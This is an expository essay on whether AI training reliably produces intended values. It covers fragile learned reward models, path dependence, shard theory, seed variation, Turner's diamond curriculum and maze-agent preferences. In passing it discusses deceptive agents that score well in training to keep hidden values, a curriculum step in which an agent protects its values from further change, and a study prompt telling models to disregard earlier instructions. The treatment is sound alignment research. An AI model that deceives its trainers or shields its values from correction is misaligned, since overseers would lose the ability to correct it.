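Designers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a second network, the reward model, on comparisons between pieces of behaviour and use its output as the reward. The agent usually trains at the same time and supplies the behaviour to compare. Even if that agent turns out well, the reward model may not have captured the task.

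In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned reward models by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new ones relearners. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler does well on the true reward but a relearner does badly.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The researchers varied the sampler's total training, up to 8 million steps, but always used 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

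McKinney and colleagues suspect the comparisons were the cause. A well-trained sampler produces mostly good running, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from bad to good, which is what a new agent needs to learn first. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. The pattern did not appear in a simple grid world, so it may not be general.

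A second experiment shows another way to fail. The agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inside half. The sampler rarely goes outside, so the reward model has little data on the cells there and sometimes gives some of them a very high reward by accident. The sampler doesn't encounter these errors, but a relearner may go straight to those cells. Some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance barely changed.

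The procedure that produced the HalfCheetah samplers worked, even though its reward models could not train new agents. These experiments measured scores rather than values, but the same could happen with values. CoinRun is the opposite case, since its reward would have been equally correct for any new agent.

Similar failures occur in language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average score on nine tasks began at 54.1, and most reasonably good reward models raised it to around 60. Reward models built on a different line of models than the language model's, including some with top scores on the benchmark, often failed to improve it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model rather than use the finished model.

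The reward model's seed belongs in $s$ along with the agent's, because a policy becomes closely tuned to the scores of the reward model it is trained on. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and size, differing only in their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The largest summarization models matched human preferences 71.4% of the time on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their top scores to different summaries, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time. Combining several reward models helped, but it could not remove errors they all shared, such as a bias toward wordy summaries.

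### Tolerance of the target

The robustness of value formation also depends on how much error the designer can accept. Suppose that a pipeline has produced 100 maze agents. In tests against other objects, 35 of them reach the red cross first at least 95% of the time, another 40 do so between 80% and 95% of the time, and another 15 between 60% and 80%. With a threshold of 95%, the estimated robustness is 35%. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises it to 75%, and lowering it to 60% raises it to 90%. The agents are the same throughout. In general, if $T$ lies inside a wider target set $T'$, then

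$$\Pr[v(d,s) \in T] \le \Pr[v(d,s) \in T']$$

for any perturbation distribution.

The designer of a maze agent can set the threshold at will. For a very powerful agent the limit is a matter of fact: how far can its values depart from human values before the results become terrible? Some alignment researchers have discussed an optimistic answer, the "robust values hypothesis", which says that a broad basin of attraction surrounds a privileged subset of human values. It combines several claims:

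1. Some subset of human values is privileged. It might be the smallest set that contains most of what is benevolent in them.
2. Values close enough to this subset are also suitable for an agent to pursue. The larger this neighbourhood is, the more robust human values are.
3. The subset is a fairly natural abstraction, so most learning algorithms that can learn about our universe efficiently have a bias towards it.
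4. Nearby values remain suitable under strong optimisation, at least in the sense that an agent pursuing them would not cause an existential catastrophe.

The width of $T$ depends on how large the neighbourhood is and how safe it is under optimisation. Only the claim about natural abstractions predicts where training will put an agent's values. Someone could therefore show that near misses are harmless without giving any reason to expect one.

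Critics object that even if most good sets of values have a basin, bad sets may have them too, and an agent picked at random could land in any of them. Defenders can reply that learning algorithms do not pick at random, but that reply depends entirely on the claim about natural abstractions, the hardest of the four claims to test.

The phrase "basin of attraction" also suggests movement towards the centre. Paul Christiano used it in this sense for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* recounts his argument that an agent with an imperfect idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants the idea improved, so its errors would shrink. The essay objects that the overseer's own preferences may be distorted, in which case the process also needs a basin around the right values. If initial errors correct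 themselves, $T$ can include agents that start out wrong. One commenter on the essay says that a broad basin would mean being graded "on a more forgiving curve", but that developers should aim for the same target either way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future shaped by goals not inherited in detail from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. His main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but does not care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would make the future nearly worthless, but he does not claim that every error would do so.

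The size of the tolerance depends on the kind of error. *On the fragility of values* accepts that values are fragile when someone is defining them, but holds that they are fairly robust once fully specified. Let $U$ measure the intended values, and let $W$ be an unrelated goal that always lies between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises $U + W$ chooses outcome $x$, while $y$ is the best outcome by $U$ alone. Then

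$$U(x) + W(x) \ge U(y) + W(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad U(x) \ge U(y) - 1$$

so the extra goal costs at most one unit of $U$, which may be trivial. Leaving out boredom has no such limit, because the agent has no reason to keep any variety at all. A commenter on the post replies that a world can produce plenty of something nobody is maximising, as ours does with carbon dioxide. That shows that an omission need not be fatal, but it gives no assurance about any particular one. Nobody has measured the tolerance for a very powerful agent, so a high estimate of $\rho$ for such an agent is only as credible as the target set behind it.

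The table gives a case of each property holding without reliable value formation, and of the reverse.

| Property | Holds, but value formation fails | Fails, but value formation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Robust performance | CoinRun agents cope with new levels but have learned to run right | Every maze agent seeks the red cross, but slight noise stops them all |
| Persistence | The choice of dataset decides a model's values, and later training hardly moves them | Every run gives the intended values, and brief fine-tuning erases them |
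| Reusable reward | CoinRun's reward is exact, but the agents learn another goal | The original agent turns out well every time, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model do not |
| Tolerant target | Near misses are harmless, but training lands far away | Only a near-perfect match will do, and training achieves it every time |

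## Whether different training runs end with the same values

In CoinRun, agents from several seeds all ran for the end wall. In the mazes, some agents went to a green line and others to a yellow gem, though they differed only in their seeds. Both results come from small networks playing simple games, and researchers disagree about what to expect elsewhere. Some think the pressure to earn reward gradually removes the peculiarities of any single run. Others think the first rewards an agent happens to get can shape everything it learns afterwards.

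### Path dependence

The forum essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a small change in training can greatly alter how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and what the network learns first has a lasting effect. If it is low, training ends in much the same place whatever happened on the way. The essay groups eight properties under the term. In a world of high path dependence, they would look roughly like this:

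- Models trained with different seeds differ from one another.
- Small changes to the set-up, such as those between two laboratories with broadly the same approach, change the final model.
- Models fall into a few distinct clusters instead of spreading along a continuous range.
- A model enters a cluster early and stays there. Slight disturbances wear off, but a strong one moves it to another cluster for good.
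- The state of a model halfway through training predicts how it will turn out.
- Interventions early in training affect the final model.
- Circuits, the parts of a network that each do a particular job, survive from early training to the end.
- No fixed rule, such as "the simplest solution wins", predicts the outcome. One has to work through the order in which the network learns things.

The essay groups these properties on the unproven suspicion that they are correlated, and accepts that each could vary separately. For example, if every maze agent first learned to seek yellow things and then switched to seeking lines late in training, the runs would agree with one another, but a test halfway through training would give the wrong forecast for all of them. If each agent instead settled early on colour or shape, more or less by chance, and never changed, a halfway test would be reliable, but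 one agent's preference would be a poor guide to another's. The essay leaves open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs tend to trade off in practice.

Developers have reasons to want a model's properties to persist through training and not to depend on its small details. If properties persist from the middle of training, a developer can check a model while it is still fairly simple and expect the result to hold later. But if those properties also depend on small details of training, a second laboratory that copies the recipe only approximately may get a model with different values.

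### Random starts and deliberate nudges

In the comments on the essay, one reader offers to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, since researchers can usually replicate their results. Another disagrees, citing a toy network with two layers of 500 neurons that learns to draw a boundary through some data. The network learns a different boundary if training includes an L1 penalty, which pushes its parameters towards zero. Even when the penalty applies only for about the first 100 steps, the resulting boundary remains for at least 5,000 steps of ordinary training.

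The general objection is that replication cannot rule out path dependence. An attractor is an end state that training reaches from many different starting points. Even if 99.9999999999999% of random starts led to one attractor, a simple change could still send training elsewhere. Only about one run in $10^{15}$ would escape by chance, about as likely as 50 fair coins all landing heads. The commenter thinks a brief early change like the L1 penalty can easily produce an outcome that rare. Someone replying in the same thread accepts this picture but does not call it path dependence, because the path barely matters over the ordinary variation of the training process.

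The two sides are using different perturbation distributions. Let $d$ be the ordinary design and $d'$ the same design with the nudge added. If the attractor lies inside the target set and the nudge leads outside it, then

$$\Pr_s[\,v(d,s)\in T\,] \approx 1, \qquad \Pr_s[\,v(d',s)\in T\,] \approx 0$$

and both statements describe the same technology. If a share $q$ of future runs will include the nudge, the robustness of value formation is about $1-q$. No number of extra seeds of design $d$ can reveal this, because none of those runs includes the nudge.

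Whether the nudge belongs in $D$ depends on whether anyone is likely to apply it. A deliberate attack might be rare, but an engineer might alter a penalty for the first hundred steps to make training more stable, without considering it a redesign. The same sensitivity could also help a developer. If the usual attractor lies outside the target set, a small early intervention might avoid it.

### Shard theory and the argument for dependence

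Another commenter expects most safety-relevant path dependence to come from training in which a model's behaviour affects its own training data. Reinforcement learning has this feature by default, because an agent's actions affect which observations it learns from. By contrast, a network trained to predict a fixed collection of text gets the same text whatever it predicts.

Shard theory, a research programme started by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, is an attempt to explain values by this kind of process. It describes an agent's values as "shards", influences on its decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that become active in particular contexts. A maze agent might have one shard that draws it to yellow things when it sees them, and another that draws it along open corridors when it doesn't. Such an agent need not be maximising any single quantity. Much of the inspiration came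 from human learning, but the theory also covers trained agents. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, a sympathetic critic, points out that it still has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

In Chan's summary, one of the theory's theses is that value formation is very path dependent and relatively independent of architecture. Its proponents do not conclude that values are a lottery, since they also claim that developers could learn to steer them through the schedule of rewards. The argument for path dependence runs as follows:

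1. An agent's current policy determines which situations it reaches and what it tries there.
2. Training updates the policy only on what happened in those episodes.
3. Each update makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so later episodes contain more of it.
4. Early reinforcement therefore influences what the agent explores and what training reinforces next, so different early episodes can lead to different values.

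In the extreme case, early experience alone determines what an agent ends up doing. This can happen when an agent starts with estimates of future reward that are too low for every action and always picks the action with the highest estimate. The first route that brings it a reward will look better than every route it has not tried, so in a predictable environment it will follow that route forever, even if a better one starts nearby.

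A milder version appears in the simplest policy-gradient method. An invented agent has the same single-parameter policy and step size as in the left-or-right example at the start, but both directions earn a return of 1, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. The first episode moves the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.62 if the agent goes right, or to 0.38 if it goes left. An agent that goes right five times in a row ends with a probability of about 0.83. About 27% of runs will go the same way in all five episodes, compared with 6% if each choice were a coin flip. Identical designs therefore produce agents that favor opposite directions, purely because of luck in the first few episodes.

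This example exaggerates the effect for modern methods. In an actor-critic algorithm, once the critic has learned that both directions give a reward of 1, neither outcome is better than expected, so the updates shrink to zero without reversing the preference that has already formed. If one direction gave more reward, continued exploration would usually correct an early mistake. The argument is therefore strongest when several goals earn equal reward or when agents stop exploring early.

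### The argument for convergence

Chan regards some path dependence from poor exploration as uncontroversial. He expects existing techniques, such as pretraining on large amounts of data or imitating human play, to cure many of the worst cases. For agents trained on a wide range of tasks, he gives a reason to expect less variation than shard theory predicts:

1. Reinforcement learning selects for policies that earn high reward on the training tasks.
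2. If a run gives an agent an idiosyncratic value that tracks reward imperfectly, pursuing that value will cost reward somewhere in training.
3. The more varied the tasks, the fewer imperfect proxies (goals that stand in for reward) will match it on all of them.
4. Training and testing will therefore select against idiosyncratic values, so different runs should end with more similar ones.

Chan makes an exception for deceptive agents, which would score well in training to protect values they could act on later. Such an agent loses no reward, so training doesn't select against it. For the third premise, he draws on research on classifiers, where rebalancing the training data is generally enough to remove many misleading correlations. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments also support the third premise, since the wrong goal became rarer as they moved the coin in more training levels.

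The shield-gathering agents pose a problem for the second premise because their imperfect proxy reduced their reward so little in short episodes that it lasted to the end of training.

Turner objects to the whole style of reasoning. In his analogy, a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but little about animals reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would outcompete other wolves, and concludes that wolves will evolve them. The rifles would be an advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, training will not necessarily produce a disposition just because it would earn more reward. Predicting whether it will requires knowing which updates occur, how strong they are, how long training lasts and what the network can easily learn.

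Turner imagines a glitch in the video game *StarCraft* that gives an enormous reward to any agent that performs a particular sequence of 300 precise actions. In a realistic amount of training, no agent will stumble on the sequence, so no update will ever reinforce it. He also points out that many goals fit the same record of rewards. An agent that people reward for telling jokes might come to value human approval, or it might value approval only until next year, along with something peculiar about cheese-making. Turner accepts as reasonable the objection that the peculiar goal is more complicated and so less likely to form, but he says this is an argument about how networks learn, which is the kind of argument he is asking for.

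However, his reply does not show that runs will diverge. If training often puts an agent in situations where two goals lead to different actions, and the agent tries acting on both, then the updates push every run in the same direction and convergence is a fair prediction. If those situations are rare, or if the agent stops exploring before it meets them, the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily and on chance in the early episodes. The disagreement is therefore largely about how thoroughly training will cover these situations, which will differ between pipelines.

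### Different architectures

Some shard theorists also claim that a large enough transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and a large enough convolutional network (a design often used for images) should end up with qualitatively similar values if they are trained on the same data in the same order. Chan calls this very controversial. His evidence against it comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks represented numbers as waves of various frequencies and combined them. A one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a plainer two-layer network with a comparable number of parameters used up to 50.

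The seed also affected what a single architecture learned. An earlier transformer used five main frequencies. Chan trained four more on the same task. Three of them used four frequencies and one used three, and the frequencies themselves also varied. Each update used the whole dataset, so the order of the examples cannot explain these differences.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that such differences amount to different algorithms. They examined single neurons, clusters of neurons and entire networks, and argue that both architectures carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of a classical theorem about remainders. The two accounts are compatible if one describes the general method and the other describes how it is carried out. We can't learn much about values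 from either, because these networks all learned to add correctly, and the question about values is what agents do when training hasn't determined the answer.

An older experiment, which *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes as a precursor, comes closer to that question. Researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data consistent with two different rules. For some types, every copy learned the same rule. For others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and the rest strongly preferred the other. The type of network therefore affected how much the result depended on chance, at least in that small task. This is evidence against architecture independence, though the networks were learning rules about language, not goals.

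### Chance variation in accuracy

The best-known evidence on seeds concerns accuracy. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

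The researchers then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will wrongly predict that it does. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66.2% across training runs, a variation that the ordinary test had not revealed. It was concentrated in one of the six main categories of test sentence, and results in the other five were reasonably consistent.

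According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the successful and unsuccessful models lie in separate basins of the training error, so moving from one basin to the other means passing through models with higher error. This fits a few distinct clusters better than a continuous range. D'Amour and colleagues also found models that scored equally but behaved differently on stress tests, in images and medical records as well as text.

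A spread from 0% to 66% is far too large for test noise to explain, but a finite test set can create smaller differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT model. Across runs, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the full range of data that the test set represents. Real differences between the fine-tuned models therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so real differences accounted for most of the variance.

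*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked agreement between models during pretraining by comparing the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to each next token. After an initial uniform phase, the models became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and then, except for the smallest, slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster. Agreement also came sooner for frequent words and for grammatical words such as "the" than for rarer words with more content. The study measured predictions, not values, but the pattern suggests that a single point in the middle of training may be a poor guide to how alike two runs will end up.

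### Chance variation in behaviour

Other studies measure something closer to a disposition, such as how readily a model complies with harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect varied between runs. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

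*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) across three fine-tuning seeds. Some biases were consistent, but others had scores near zero with some seeds and much higher scores with others. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern that correlated strongly with the biases of a fully fine-tuned model. The average shows what a pipeline tends to produce, but it is less useful to people who will use one particular model, since that model comes from a single run.

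The clearest recent example from reinforcement learning itself is *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to decide whether to speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. To test how much the content of the model's written reasoning affected its decision, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. If filler changes more decisions than cutting does, then the half of the reasoning that remained after cutting influenced the decision. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

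Mendi and Bent then trained the model three times with the same reward, given only for correct decisions. The gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant when tested on many conversations, but one had the opposite sign to the other two. A second reward, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning, gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by less than 0.06, while runs with the first reward differ by as much as 0.18. Anyone who trained one model per reward could have reported a large benefit from the bonus, a small one or a slight harm, depending on the seeds.

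Testing a model on more conversations makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it gives no information about what another training run would produce. Mendi and Bent therefore count each training run as one data point. Their results are evidence that reinforcement learning can be erratic, but they measured how much an agent relies on reasoning rather than what it pursues, so the results don't show whether its values are erratic too.

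### Chance variation in preferences

The maze experiments remain the closest evidence on the goals of reinforcement learning agents, because they recorded which object each agent went for when training had not determined the choice. Based on these experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold if someone retrains it with a different seed. They suspect that similar outliers exist among large models but consider it infeasible to repeat such experiments on frontier systems.

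Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) began to study this question in smaller language models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on data in which the share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority, out of all its answers that match either side, so a score of 0.5 means the model favours neither.

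The main experiment was repeated with three seeds. Across the three models and five sequences of training methods, the typical standard deviation of the score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Design changes had much larger effects. For a Llama model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, raising the share of Democratic answers from 40% to 60% raised the score from 0.26 to 0.72, a change about eleven times the typical seed deviation for that pipeline. However, three seeds can easily miss a rare outlier. The seed figures also combine all eleven mixtures, including lopsided ones that leave the score little room to vary.

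A comparison of GRPO with preference optimisation gives modest support to the argument for dependence. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to a question and training favours the better ones, so the seed affects which answers the model learns from. Preference optimisation uses a fixed set of answers. On two of the models, the deviation was 0.064 when GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 when preference optimisation followed it. On the third model, the deviation was almost the same with GRPO (0.025) as with preference optimisation (0.023).

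Liu and colleagues also varied the starting point by giving eleven copies of the Llama model different political leanings before training each one further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every copy close to neutral, while preference optimisation on balanced data left them near their starting positions. Path dependence was therefore low with supervised fine-tuning and high with preference optimisation. This supports a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that path dependence probably varies between training processes.

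Even models with similar final preference scores could differ in how easily their answers changed. Some copies were neutral after their first training stage and became Democratic-leaning in the next. When a prompt told them to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, they switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Copies that went from Republican-leaning to Democratic-leaning switched on only 2%. But when the researchers weakened the changes that the final stage had made to the network, the previously neutral copies switched on 13% of such questions and the previously Republican-leaning ones on 59%.

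These scores may not measure values well, however. The training data had numbered answer options, and when Liu and colleagues showed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture reversed in most cases, so that models trained on more Democratic answers now gave fewer of them. The researchers conclude that the models had learned preferences about the option numbers. A preference that changes with the order of the options is not a stable preference for an outcome. The small differences between seeds therefore show that training reliably produced some habit of answering, but not that it reliably produced a political value.

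## Whether a training history predicts the values it produces

An agent's values can depend heavily on its training and still be easy to predict. In Liu and colleagues' survey experiments, for example, anyone who knew the mix of answers in a model's training data could have made a good guess at the model's own answers. This sensitivity is a problem mainly when developers don't know a rule that connects the training to the values. If they know one, they can use the sensitivity to get different values by changing the training.

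### Sensitivity and unpredictability

Suppose a developer trains maze agents under two designs and records how often each agent picks a cross over a ring. Under the first design nearly every agent picks the cross about 90% of the time, and under the second about 10%. Now suppose instead that each design produces a mixture, with half of its agents at 90% and half at 10%, depending on the seed. The overall spread is the same in both cases, but its source is different. If $y$ is the measured preference, its variance splits into two parts:

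$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_d\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid d]\big) + \mathrm{E}_d\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid d)\big]$$

The total variation has two parts, the variation between designs and the variation between seeds of the same design. The total is 0.16 in both cases. In the first case, almost all of it lies between designs, so knowing the design is enough to forecast an agent's preference. In the second, all of it lies between seeds, so a forecast based on the design is no better than chance.

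Low variation between seeds makes it possible to forecast an agent's values, but developers still need to find a rule that links training to values. To be useful, the rule must work from a short description of the training and apply to pipelines that nobody has run yet. Repeating a simulated run exactly reproduces its result, but a developer needs the forecast before paying for the run or creating an agent that might be dangerous.

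### Steering values through training

Supporters of shard theory, which traces an agent's values to past reinforcement, think developers can find such a rule and use it. Turner writes in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) that there are probably "skillful and appropriate schedules of cognitive updates" that lead to an agent with predictable and desirable behaviour. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* proposes a plan based on this idea, in which researchers would first master the theory of value formation and develop tools to examine trained values inside a network. They would then use both to instil a chosen value, such as niceness, in a powerful language model, and leave the rest of the alignment problem to people working with that model.

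The plan needs a forward map $f$ that takes a training design $d$ to the values it usually produces. It also needs a way to run the map backwards, from a target set $T$ to a design that reaches it:

$$\text{find } d \ \text{ such that } \ f(d) \in T$$

Several designs may reach the target, and any of them will do. There may also be none among the designs a developer can afford.

Choosing a design that will produce the intended values requires a more accurate rule than predicting the values a given design will produce. Suppose that 1% of possible designs would produce the intended values, and that a rule correctly classifies 95% of the designs that would succeed and 95% of those that would fail. Out of 10,000 designs, the rule would select 95 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only about 16% of the selected designs would work. A developer could train agents from the selected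 designs and discard the failures, provided that the agents are safe to test and the tests reveal their values.

### The diamond curriculum

Turner's essay tries to show what a suitable schedule might look like. It adapts an older problem, described in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, of specifying an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond was convenient because its physical definition is clear. Turner's agent only has to make a lot of diamonds, and it may value other things too. He uses diamonds to avoid the question of what people ultimately want, so an agent that kills everyone doesn't count as a failure in his story. He presents the story as a plausible template with many invented details, and considers language models a more likely route to advanced AI.

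The curriculum runs as follows:

1. Pretrain a very large network to predict many kinds of data, with more material about diamonds than usual, so that it forms a concept of diamond.
2. Train it to imitate people acting in a simulation, including some who walk up to diamonds because they want them. Then transfer it to a robot in the real world.
3. Start reinforcement learning, with a reward for approaching diamonds. Swap in a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalise the robot for approaching those.
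4. Set harder and harder tasks, such as simulated chess and real mazes. Each one ends with a diamond nearby and a reward.
5. Offer gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain brings a penalty, while taking a 50% chance of five brings a reward, which favours the choice that yields more diamonds on average.
6. Continue until the agent understands its own training well enough to protect its values from further change.

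By the third step, the network already has a concept of diamond and knows how to walk. Turner expects the updates to link the two in a simple way, roughly "IF diamond seen, THEN move towards it". A tendency to approach anything shiny would earn the same reward at first, but less once the objects are swapped. He also argues that the agent cannot be manipulating its training at this point, because it doesn't know about the training and hasn't learned to plan far ahead.

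Turner thinks the intended value will weaken mostly smoothly as mistakes in the reward increase. This is plausible for random mistakes, such as an occasional reward when no diamond is near. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. If the person giving the rewards cannot tell cut glass from diamond, each reward for glass strengthens the agent's tendency to seek things that look like diamonds to that person, and further training will make the problem worse.

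The fourth step is supposed to make the agent more capable without changing what it wants. Training reinforces a maze-solving habit only in mazes, but it reinforces the diamond value after every task. An agent that seeks diamonds already earns the reward, so a replacement goal built from the more advanced concepts it learns later would add little reward. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept. The curriculum therefore relies on path dependence, since a value that forms early has to keep later ones from replacing it.

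The finished agent also values power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval. As it reflects on itself, it reconciles these with its diamond value in what Turner calls a "values handshake". He expects the diamond value to dominate because training has strengthened it most.

Turner's open questions include how to ensure that the diamond concept and the diamond value form at all, and whether the value would survive if the agent stopped thinking of itself as a robot and realised it was a program on a server farm. He thinks present-day models can help with the early steps, because he expects their late training to resemble the early training of much larger ones. As support, he cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks with different architectures learned the examples in standard datasets in a similar order. But the pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets, and the order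 in which a network learns to classify images is only weak evidence about how an agent's goals develop over training.

### Objections to the curriculum

The alignment researcher Nate Soares replied within days in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that a robot trained only on diamonds never learns to think, and that tasks that teach it to think will also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. If a goal related to diamonds does form, he expects many similar goals to form with it, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being near diamonds regardless of how many there are.

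Soares expects the worst trouble when the agent starts to reflect on these goals, because the outcome depends on how it settles conflicts between them. He compares this to a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may side with the weaker feeling.

In his reply to Soares, Turner points out that the curriculum does contain tasks that require thought. He accepts that other goals will form, but asks why they would replace the diamond value instead of existing alongside it. He agrees that the diamond value may fail to form properly and calls this a main way the plan could go wrong, though he thinks fairly simple measures could prevent it. As for reflection, he argues that an agent that chooses plans mostly by how many diamonds they lead to would reject a plan to adopt values that lead to fewer.

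That last argument depends on the diamond value still controlling the agent's decisions when it begins to reflect. One commenter on Soares's essay doubts this, because a drive for power or scientific discovery would be more closely tied to the planning involved in reflection. Another suggests also training the agent while it reflects, by rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This leaves open how strongly a value learned in mazes would be active while the agent was thinking about itself.

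Thomas Kwa's essay *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) examines a more general plan, which aims at corrigibility instead of diamonds. Kwa and David Udell listed what would have to be true for it to work. The map from reward schedules to behaviour must not be "hopelessly complicated", and researchers must have enough data and good enough tools for inspecting networks to work backwards from a behaviour to the schedule that would produce it. The relationships they find in today's models must also hold for more powerful models and across many training settings. Finally, the agent's tendencies must settle into stable values by a predictable process, such as bargaining between shards, before an unpredictable one, such as alien philosophical reflection, takes over.

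Kwa also argues that developers cannot rely on behaviour alone, because of the ambiguity seen in CoinRun. They need a test that distinguishes between the possible goals, or a way to look inside the network. He is unsure whether these problems are any easier than the conventional two, finding the right objective and making the agent pursue it. Turner objected that the conventional split works against the way minds tend to learn. Kwa then weakened his claim, saying that if the conventional split is sound, it isn't clear that shard theory's version is substantially easier.

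In a long comment on Turner's essay, a reader questions the path dependence that the curriculum relies on. The commenter argues that each update to a very large network changes the parameters only slightly, so the network responds almost linearly and the order of events should matter less. Larger networks also train on more data, however, which the commenter says might make the order matter again. The commenter also finds it too good to be true that gradient descent would depart from ideal statistical learning in exactly the way alignment needs. Turner rightly replied that this is no reason for the plan to fail, but experiments that vary network size are still needed to address the doubt about large networks.

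Another commenter proposes studying the question experimentally, by training a million agents with different rewards, seeing how close each comes to valuing diamonds, and using the results to design the next batch. The commenter concedes that the agents that seem best may only be better at lying.

### Maze agents with one or two goals

Brown and Young ran a similar experiment on a small scale, with agents far too simple to lie. The agents learned to reach objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, ring and diamond). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. Blue second goals would have added little, because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image and are therefore interchangeable.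 This gave 96 agents with two training stages and 12 with one, or 108 in all.

The tests also used a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow lozenge. The resulting 24 objects form the 276 pairs mentioned earlier. In training, an agent had only needed to reach a single goal, so its reward did not determine how it should choose between, for example, a green ring and a blue circle.

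The first question was whether the agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, and predicted each choice from the difference between two scores:

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead for $A$ over $B$ means the agent reaches $A$ ten times as often as $B$. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to circles and circles to crosses, so a good fit is evidence that an agent's preferences are consistent. For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is the average for a larger set of 298 agents, which the researchers also used for their predictive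 model.

The 89.73% shows that an agent's choices predict its other choices well, but not that its training history predicts them. To test whether training history does, Brown and Young compared the scores of the 108 agents by history and found several patterns.

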